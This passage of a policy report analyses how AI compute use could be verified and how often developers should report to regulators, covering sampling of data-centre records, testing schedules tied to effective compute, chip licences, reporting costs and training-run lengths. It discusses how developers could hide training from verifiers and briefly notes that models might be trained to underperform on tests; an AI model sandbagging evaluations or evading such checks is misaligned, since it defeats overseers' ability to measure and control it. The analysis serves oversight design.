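What counts is the number of checks since the violation began. If 1% of the records remain false, the chances of discovery are these:

| Checks per day | After 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

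With a continuous record, new evidence is always available, so inspecting more often adds work only if the verifier also wants more checks in total. A verifier who makes 300 checks a month can switch to ten a day with no extra work, whereas switching from monthly to daily inspection required ten times as many inspections under Shavit's formula.

The number of checks needed to find a run of a fixed size depends on the size of the data centre. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP takes up 9.6% of that, and if the same share of the records is false, 30 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false record. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the same run takes up only 0.64% of the work, and the verifier needs 465 checks for the same chance, which is still a small number for an automated system.

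The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record and never rejects a true one. The verifier can make up for missed false records by running more checks, but wrongly rejected records are harder to deal with. If one honest record in 1,000 fails because of a software error, 300 checks a month will produce at least one failure in about a quarter of months. The agreement would soon collapse if a state treated every failure as a violation, but cheats could blame software errors if it excused them all. Cankaya wants the two sides to find out in advance which faults are common, and to agree on what happens after a failed check.

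Sampling the existing records can't reveal a chip that is secretly training if it has no record. Chips also break down. Based on Meta's failures while training Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day at a site with 100,000 chips. The verifier therefore has to compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the same time, as the auditor of a compute disclosure does with idle chips. Chips at sites unknown to the verifier have no taps or meters.

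### What recording and checking cost

| Method | Extra cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built-in readings a second | No measurable slowdown | Tests by Rahman and Tajdari |
| Detailed profiling of each operation | 1,200–5,300% more running time | Rahman and Tajdari's account of another method |
| Storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips | At most about €22.5 million in hard drives | Estimate by Cankaya and colleagues |
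| 11,000 cryptographic proofs a day for a site with 200,000 chips and a model of 13 billion weights | 100 chips, or 0.05% of the site | Cankaya's calculation from a published test |
| The same number of proofs for a model 100 times as large | 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the site | Cankaya's extrapolation |

The profiling method is Wave, which identifies different kinds of inference from detailed counters inside the chip. It reads the counters with a tool that programmers use to find slow spots in their software. Its code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists tests on three NVIDIA chip models, including the H100. Profiling this way would stretch a one-hour job to between 13 and 54 hours, which is too slow for frontier training. A verifier might instead profile one second of work in every thousand, which would add only 1.2% to 5.3% to the running time. The measurement would then no longer be continuous,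 and the AI developer must not be able to predict which seconds will be profiled.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storage would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre. This estimate is deliberately high because they assume that the developer keeps every word of every answer, uncompressed, in the bulky format used for sending it.

Cryptographic proofs let a developer show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. A single proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes one chip about 13 minutes, so proving everything would be far too slow, but proving a sample is practical. According to Cankaya's figures, 11,000 proofs a day would cover one request in 1.6 million, and if all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. His figure for larger models is extrapolated from measurements of much smaller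 ones. For now he prefers repeating the work on sealed-off computers, but he would switch to proofs if they become good enough.

### Prototypes in 2026

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works on real chips, though only on the small machines described above. The network tap exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have built the individual parts to run at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Unlike commercial taps, however, this one would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state.

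The other components are also at an early stage. Cankaya has written a program that reproduces the exact results of a model with four billion weights. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run first experiments on wiping the memory of AI chips and is studying whether taps can work on the fastest cables in a data centre. Cankaya asked that *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of a verification system, stress that the system is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

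More people are working on the problem. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying claims about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by one of the hosts, the research organisation FAR.AI. The topics included repeating computations. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended a separate workshop on what to build for AI treaties. But a complete system that records, commits, samples and repeats the work of a whole data centre still seems some way off.

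### Whether to verify inference first

Researchers disagree about whether to build this system for inference first or to cover training from the start. Inference is easier to record because a group of a few hundred chips can run a finished model on its own, so the tapped cables carry mostly questions, answers and files. Training chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights, so Cankaya would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. Those cables carry so much data that the taps would probably record only random portions of it. With those taps, the verifier would no longer "capture everything" from training and would again be sampling the evidence itself.

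Verifying inference could also be enough to enforce a ban on large training runs. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes, so other states need a way to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya and Rahman both work.) If the verified inference accounts for nearly all of the chips' capacity, little was left for training.

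The difficulty is in "nearly everything". The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* would be confident that verifying inference substantially slowed training only if a system met at least one of three conditions:

- It accounts for more than 95% of the computation.
- It wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secret run would keep losing the model it was training.
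- It repeats outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data.

The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these levels, and other figures suggest that all three would be hard to reach. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, 7% of a company's compute is idle, so the company would miss the first target unless it gave the idle chips work that the verifier could check. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of one group of chips takes tens of minutes, which rules out doing it every few minutes. The method behind Cankaya and colleagues' worst case leaves up to 0.5% of the output capacity for hidden data, which is 50 times what the third target allows if the two percentages measure the same thing.

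The case for starting with inference is also weaker if the rules allow training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development. A system that covers only inference would leave that half unexamined, including the experiments that a cap on capabilities research is meant to limit. Auditors could test finished models until a system for training is ready, but those tests would come too late to prevent the training that produced the models.

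Rahman and Tajdari's readings could cover research chips much sooner, because they require no taps and work for both training and inference. They would suit a domestic regulator best, because it can punish a company that falsifies them. Rival states would first need the protected sensors. Cankaya would still want to know what the chips were computing.

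## Schedules that change with compute growth or risk

An interval that suits the data centres of 2026 may be too long a year later, whether it is the time between sensor readings, random chip inspections or reports. Some companies and researchers therefore propose changing the interval as compute grows, as a chip does more computing, or when there are signs of danger or cheating. AI companies' safety policies, which set how often a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, come closest to a working example. Regulators could use the same triggers to time reports or inspections.

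### Tests at multiples of effective compute

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training runs, and every three months. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better methods. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have needed 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP with older algorithms, its effective compute is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures of a model's ability, such as its error in predicting unseen text.

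The three-month rule was meant to account for progress that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning or giving a model better tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites methods of this kind that improve a finished model by the same amount as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute.

Anthropic also built in a safety margin by designing its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided a warning, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test, and by another factor of 1.5 before it reached the danger level. Training could continue during that 1.5-fold increase while staff carried out the tests. If the tests gave a warning and the necessary safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

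Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI promised to test at every twofold increase in effective compute during training runs, according to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind aimed, in its first Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic thought a twofold trigger might suit its own later, more dangerous models.

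### How many months a multiple takes

If compute grows at a steady rate, the time between two tests is:

interval in months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate used in the formula. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute covers only raw compute. If algorithms also double the effect of compute every nine months, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) put the growth of available computing power at eightfold a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In that example, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year.

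| Yearly growth | Basis | Months to grow 2x | Months to grow 4x | Months to grow 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6x | Worldwide computing capacity, Epoch AI | 8.7 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| 5x | Frontier training compute, Epoch AI | 5.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 8x | Amodei, 2023 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| 9x | Example from Anthropic | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 12.6x | Fivefold compute growth plus better algorithms | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
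| 81x | Twice the rate of progress in Anthropic's example | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At all but the fastest of these rates, a fourfold increase takes more than six months, so most tests would have come due under Anthropic's three-month rule. The compute trigger would have mattered more if progress had sped up sharply. If growth slowed to 2.6-fold a year, a company that tested only after each sixfold increase would go almost two years between tests.

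The formula describes average growth from one model to the next, but tests can come much closer together within a single run. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Suppose the developer's previous model used a tenth as much compute and the same algorithms. The new model passes the old one's total on day 10 and reaches twice that total on day 20, four times on day 40 and eight times on day 80. A twofold trigger therefore leads to three tests, on days 20, 40 and 80, and a fourfold trigger to only one, on day 40. If the old model had narrowly avoided a warning, the new one could reach the danger level on day 60, so staff would have 20 days to finish the test triggered on day 40.

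Anthropic found this kind of schedule hard to keep. After the schedule's first year, it reported that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin that the fourfold trigger needed to be safe, because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

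Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from acting against its developers' intentions. These extra reports depend on the company's own judgement, so the 30 days may begin some time after the model becomes capable of posing those risks.

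### Licences that run out with use

The interval between checks can also depend on how much computing a chip has done. Under offline licensing, an idea from research on chip security, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which can cover a set amount of use. When the chip reaches that limit, its owner has to apply for a new licence, and the regulator can ask what the chip has been doing or send an inspector before granting it.

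A licence for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% utilisation and about 116 days at 10%. A chip twice as fast would need a new licence after about two weeks at 40%. The regulator would therefore check the chips that do the most computation most often, without revising the schedule. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, unless someone broke the lock that enforces the limit.

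The licences also limit how much a developer can compute between renewals. With 100,000 chips, the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the limit is 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. To limit that site to 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to cut each licence to about 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which would last less than two days at 40% utilisation. Nobody could review 1.5 million licences by hand every two days, so most renewals would have to be automatic.

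The scheme also needs meters that owners can't tamper with, which Ansari estimates would not be in general use before late 2031. A late renewal could stop even honest developers' work.

The same arithmetic could set an inspection interval for a whole site or country, but no published proposal appears to use a formula to tie sampling frequency to industry-wide compute. Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect as the stock grows, but the verifier still chooses the interval. A simple rule would be to inspect the largest data centre each time it could have performed another 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would have meant a visit every 29 days in September 2024 and every 46 hours in November 2026. If the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the interval will be about 14 hours by November 2027. Inspectors can't travel that often, so the verifier would have to switch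 to continuous records or raise the 10^26 FLOP limit.

### Tighter limits when risk rises

Growth in compute is a poor guide to when a particular danger will appear. Amodei argued that AI's general improvement is predictable but that the arrival of specific skills, such as helping to build biological weapons, is not. Some proposals therefore use measurements of ability or risk to trigger a change in schedule.

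In one plan from the AI Futures Project, the government would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Officials would measure the abilities of the companies' internal models and adjust the percentages in response. The safety share would start at about 5%, because companies might use it to make their models more capable, and rise once the rules were working.

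The group sees fixed percentages as having a drawback, because most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer to gain time later, when the risks are greater and the models could help with safety research. This favors limits that tighten as models improve, and auditors would then need to measure often enough to know when to tighten them.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each stayed at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The group thinks such a regime might hold the total risk to around 40%, compared with 75% at full speed.

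These numbers are illustrative guesses, and METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no such numerical estimates. A monthly limit implies a new assessment at least every month. If models improved greatly within a week, monthly assessments would be too slow unless the assessors had predicted the improvement.

Fist and colleagues propose redirecting compute only after automated research crosses a danger threshold. IFP, the institute that published the plan, argues that concrete thresholds could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who doubts that automated research will speed up AI very much can accept strict limits above a high threshold, because they don't expect the limits to ever apply.

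Rules tied to risk can also loosen just as a company's competitors become more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated.

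### More checks after an anomaly

A verifier can save work by making few checks until something looks wrong, then making many. Anthropic used a similar idea for its model tests. It might start with simple multiple-choice questions and carry out a thorough evaluation only if the model did well on them. If a model passed a danger level during training and nobody noticed, the company would update its policy, for example by testing more often.

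Suppose a verifier has continuous records and checks ten of them a day, and one honest record in 1,000 fails because of a software error. An honest developer will then have three or four failed checks a year. If the verifier responds to each failure with 100 checks a day for three days, it will make about 4,600 checks a year, compared with 36,500 if it made 100 every day.

The extra checks also help to distinguish software errors from cheating. If 1% of the records are false, the 300 checks have an 84% chance of producing at least two more failures, compared with about 4% for an honest developer. The verifier could treat one failure as routine and start a formal investigation after two more.

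However, the extra checks begin only after the first failure. At ten checks a day, the first failure can take more than ten days to appear, and a short violation may be over by then. The developer will also notice the increase and may stop cheating. If it has already committed to its records, though, the verifier can still check the earlier ones.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

A regulator can also control the number of reports by changing the compute threshold instead of the deadlines. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 by the time it was written. Each additional model above a reporting threshold creates work for both the developer and the regulator. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the threshold rises at the same rate, the rule will still cover only models close to the frontier, and the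 number of reports should stay roughly steady.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June 2024. By November 2026, it would have had to rise to about 4.9 × 10^26, close to the estimated training compute of Grok 4, to stay at the same distance from the frontier. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed above, it would have had to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering models of the same ability. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 400, so the regulator has to decide whether the threshold is meant to limit paperwork or to identify dangerous models.

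Lawmakers have usually let officials decide when to change compute thresholds. The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower its threshold without a new act of parliament, to reflect changes such as better algorithms. President Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update its threshold "as needed on a regular basis". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the same power to a new state agency. Under SB 53, by January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including its definition of a frontier model.

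Ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with compute growth. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests revisiting thresholds and counting rules every three or six months. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it more than doubles in six months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that Congress could allow an agency to change a rule first and collect public comments afterwards. It also cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. Even a threshold that is meant to adapt may therefore need a fixed review date.

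A legislature could avoid repeated revisions by defining the threshold in effective compute, for instance as 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, much as some payments are adjusted for inflation. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and the adjustment would not account for new safeguards that made large models less dangerous.

### Disputed triggers

A compute trigger is easier to dispute than a calendar date because it depends on how the developer counts its compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but left out the cost of the more powerful model that V3 learned from. A developer that counted its compute in the same way could delay a test or a report for months. Effective compute is even easier to dispute because the result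 depends on which measure of performance is used.

Measurements of AI capabilities can also conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models of 2026 started a faster trend in capabilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a law had required monthly instead of quarterly reports once progress accelerated, Anthropic's results would have triggered the change but Epoch AI's would not. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the models further on the tested tasks.

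Even if no one cheats, agreement that AI has reached a milestone may come too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start around when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They worry that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

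A fixed maximum interval limits the damage from such disputes. Anthropic's policies of 2023 and 2026 both set one, along with triggers that require tests or reports sooner. If effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, it grows about 3.5-fold in six months. A six-month limit would therefore require a report before compute had grown fourfold, Anthropic's original trigger, even if the company disputed every other reason to report.

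## The case for infrequent reporting

When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in 2024, two American trade associations recommended reports once or twice a year instead. They were the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2024) and SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software, publishing and data companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wanted reports once a year. None of the three opposed reporting itself. Other critics think that training compute is the wrong thing to report at any interval, or that governments will misuse the power to demand reports.

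### What a report costs

The only official estimate of the work involved in reporting appears to be from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, and it gave no monetary figure. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the EU's notification requirement or the state laws.

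If fifteen companies shared the estimated 5,000 hours, each would spend 333 hours, or about 83 hours per report, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. The Chamber calls 333 hours the maximum, but it is the minimum, since five companies sharing the same total would spend 1,000 hours each. All three associations consider the estimate too low, though none offers its own. The Chamber says a report would need work from infrastructure, model development and testing teams, business staff who forecast customers' demand for compute, and lawyers.

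A year of reporting would cost less than 0.5% as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even if the Bureau's estimate of 333 hours is ten times too low. At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000. The training run takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Companies may mind the lost time more than the money, because the specialists who test a new model would also have to describe the tests.

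How much work frequent reporting adds depends on how much staff have to repeat for each report. A company that gathers everything by hand repeats all the work each time. If it builds a database of its computing jobs, as Dean and Larsen propose, it does most of this work only once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building the database takes 3,000 hours, maintaining it takes 500 hours a year, and checking each report takes eight hours. The table compares the hours for maintenance and checking with 83 hours per report by hand. It leaves out the 3,000 hours of building.

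| Reports | Hours per year, by hand | Hours per year, from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 83 | 508 |
| Half-yearly | 167 | 516 |
| Quarterly | 333 | 532 |
| Monthly | 1,000 | 596 |
| Fortnightly | 2,167 | 708 |
| Daily | 30,400 | 3,420 |

This company would do better to prepare quarterly reports by hand. If reports were due every two weeks, the database would save about 1,460 hours a year and break even in just over two years. But a company that expects a new government to drop the rule, as happened with this one within months, has good reason not to build the database.

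Software can add up chip-hours, but the Bureau also wanted companies to report their plans for the next six months, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. People have to write those parts, and lawyers will want to check them. Much of this information changes slowly, so a regulator could ask for figures every fortnight and a written account once or twice a year. The Bureau would also have accepted a simple notice from a company with nothing new to report. CCIA found the wording on this unclear, and wanted companies to be able to confirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still in operation.

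Follow-up questions also limit how often companies can report. CCIA wanted companies to have 60 days, instead of 30, to answer the Bureau's questions after each notification. A company that notified the Bureau on 15 April would then answer by mid-June, a month before its next notification on 15 July. With fortnightly notifications, it could receive four more sets of questions before answering the first. Fortnightly reports are therefore practical only if officials rarely have questions about them.

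The cost argument is about frequency, and it works much better against frequent written reports than against frequent figures.

### A common way of counting compute

Some of the cost of reporting comes from uncertainty about what to count. The Bureau's draft defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If a developer counted the pair as one, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would be counted as 8 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. CCIA found the definition of training unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

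CCIA and SIIA recommend the principles for measuring training compute in the *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum argues that compute thresholds need clear measurement standards to achieve their aim. Erben and colleagues, writing for the EU's purposes, also see a need for standard methods.

A company that has to report under several laws would benefit most from infrequent reporting. If one law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and another leaves it out, the company has to calculate and be ready to defend two totals, which may fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. SIIA wanted the Bureau to align its requirements with those of other countries to reduce this duplication.

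A common standard saves work on every report, so it saves more when reports are frequent, which weakens the cost argument for infrequent reporting. However, the Forum's members helped to write principles that could determine whether they have to report. A regulator could adopt the arithmetic in those principles and still decide for itself which activities to count.

### Whether training compute is still worth reporting

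When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation (training one model on another's answers), synthetic data and further training in reasoning. All of these can use a lot of compute, but regulators often don't count it.

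Capability also comes increasingly from compute that developers use after training. Reasoning models often give better answers when they use more compute to work through a problem before answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

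Ten thousand is four factors of ten, so each would have to be worth about 5.6 times more training. At the bottom of the cited range, the model would perform as if trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eight times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although its actual training compute is a tenth of the threshold. Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few factors of ten, but that developers are finding ways to go further. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

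*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the US technology think tank ITIF, had already called compute a poor measure of risk. ITIF wanted a model's performance to trigger reports instead, with thresholds that change as AI improves. This would catch small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. Developers would also have to test many more models, which would take up the specialists' time that the Chamber wants to save. Compute is an easy way to decide which models to test first, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts it as a stand-in until better measures are ready.

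Ord doesn't think regulators have to abandon compute thresholds either. The most capable models are still likely to need a lot of training compute, and they also benefit from extra inference. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets, or adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. But he warns that a second threshold would make the rules more complex.

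Companies could also report all their compute use instead of single training runs, as under California's plan. A full account would include distillation, synthetic data and inference, but it could still hide a few answers that used very large amounts of compute. If a company used 100,000 times the usual compute on one request in a million, its total inference compute would rise by only 10%, which could look like ordinary growth in demand. The regulator would also need to know the largest amounts of compute the company used on single tasks.

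The data since Ord's analysis do not clearly show how fast training compute is losing importance. In 2025, Ord thought pre-training compute was growing more slowly than its earlier rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI still estimates that total training compute is growing fivefold a year, but there is little evidence about the newest closed models.

If training compute has become a poor measure, it is equally poor in yearly and fortnightly reports, so the objection is to the measure rather than to frequent reporting. Part of Ord's analysis even supports more frequent reports, because it describes a way models could improve quickly. A company could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. It started with no knowledge of the game and took 36 hours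 to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. If it did, each cycle might be much shorter than the time between major pre-training runs, and outsiders might notice nothing until a release. A yearly report could miss the entire improvement. Ord thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them soon.

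### Reports that nobody reads

Officials also need time to study the reports. CCIA warned that quarterly reports would force the Bureau to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that too much data could make the reports less useful. Suppose 15 companies report, each report takes 40 hours to study, and an official works 1,800 hours a year. Quarterly reports would then occupy between one and two officials, fortnightly reports about nine, and daily reports about 122. For comparison, Fist and colleagues recommend a staff of 184 for all of CAISI's work.

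Given these numbers, the workload is a strong argument against daily reports, unless software does most of the reading, but a weak one against quarterly reports. Regulators may find it harder to get expertise than time to read the reports. Fist and colleagues think the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with technical developments in AI. That is a reason to start with a few short reports, but also to start early, because a regulator that receives no data has little chance to learn how to use it.

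SIIA wanted the Bureau to ask only for information critical to national security. Chaudhry (2024) responded to the same consultation for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* proposed expanding the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of safety tests and practices. It also proposed a register of large collections of chips, which officials could use to check a company's figures without asking it for a longer report.

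Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, would rather settle which events are important enough to disclose immediately than debate how often companies should report. A company's decision to double its compute for automated research might qualify, while officials would learn little from a year of unchanged fortnightly reports. Reporting less often doesn't imply disclosing less. Sarah Williamson, an investment specialist they cite, wants companies to treat more events as important.

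But the company would normally judge what is important, and, as with a threshold rule, officials couldn't be sure what its silence meant. An occasional report on a fixed date would at least require the company to state that nothing had changed.

### Misuse by governments and large companies

Fist and colleagues judge policies by five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
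- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

The criterion about cautious companies is an argument for a legal duty to publish how companies divide their compute, although Fist and colleagues oppose one. If publication is voluntary, the most open companies are at a disadvantage, because their rivals can read what they publish without publishing as much themselves.

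The risk that officials will misuse the reports is harder to dismiss. The Bureau based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies and other defence needs. It wanted the reports partly for safety, but also to decide whether the government should stimulate development of particular models for the defence industry. A company might reasonably worry about what else officials would do with its plans for the next six months of training.

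Events in 2026 give this worry more weight. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos without specific legal authority or a concrete threshold. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so would have risked worsening its relationship with the government. Regular reports on planned training would let officials apply such pressure before a model was finished.

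But the administration was able to intervene without a reporting law. ARI proposes to address the risk of misuse by writing minimum federal standards for companies' safety frameworks. Lawmakers could also specify what officials may do with compute reports, which would give companies something to cite in court but would not stop officials who rely on informal threats. Reporting less often would not help much, because a yearly list of planned training runs would show officials where to apply pressure almost as well as a quarterly one. The risk of misuse is mainly an argument against giving the government this information at all, and is a weaker argument against published figures or private audits.

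Some critics would limit who may demand reports. *Be It Enacted*, a draft federal bill by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, would impose a three-year bar on new state laws that require AI disclosures. If Congress passed it before California acted, it could block the quarterly compute accounts that the state is considering. But the draft also includes disclosure duties, such as an explanation of how companies adapt their services for children. It is therefore an argument against separate state rules and leaves open how often companies should report to a federal regulator.

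Reporting could also favour large companies, because a start-up has fewer people to do the work. SIIA raised this concern, and ITIF thought the rule would burden open-source projects, whose models don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession. The Bureau had already said that every company above its thresholds was a well-resourced technology company. For an open-source model, the organisation that runs the training could report the compute, even if thousands of people later hold copies of the weights. As large training runs became cheaper, the rule would cover smaller organisations unless the Bureau raised the thresholds, which it expected to update over time.

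## Whether a report can arrive before a training run ends

Reporting once or twice a year, as the American trade associations wanted, would cost companies little. But the largest data centres can now finish a training run above the legal thresholds within days, so yearly reports would mostly describe models that already exist. Whether that is good enough depends on how the verifier wants to use the information.

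### How long a run takes

Rearranging the earlier formula for training compute gives the length of a run:

run length (seconds) = training compute (FLOP) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes them about three days. A million chips would complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about three days.

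The table applies the same assumptions to data centres that Epoch AI tracks, including a Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It also includes a training run the size of Grok 4's, which is the largest with a public estimate.

| Data centre | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
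| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 3.6 days | 36 days | 179 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days | 9.6 days |
| Meta Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.9 hours | 19 hours | 3.9 days |

These times are approximate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives an August 2026 estimate of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for that site, which would lengthen the run of 10^26 FLOP from 1.9 days to 2.6. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, and the same run would take almost six days on a third of the 1.5 million chips. But training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would roughly halve all the times.

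Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP starts on a random date. The chance that at least one reporting date falls before it ends is:

| Reporting interval | 100,000 chips (29 days) | Colossus 2 (1.9 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 100% | 14% |
| Quarter | 32% | 2% |
| Year | 8% | 0.5% |

A deadline that starts when a run crosses a threshold has a similar problem. In two weeks, the longest the EU allows for a notification, Colossus 2 could perform 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Grok 4's estimated total. In a quarter it could perform 4.7 × 10^27. These amounts will double every seven months as long as the largest site's capacity does. Reports triggered by a fixed threshold will therefore increasingly describe finished models, unless developers have to send them before training begins. The EU's rule leads to a report before training only if the developer learns early enough that the model will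 cross the threshold.

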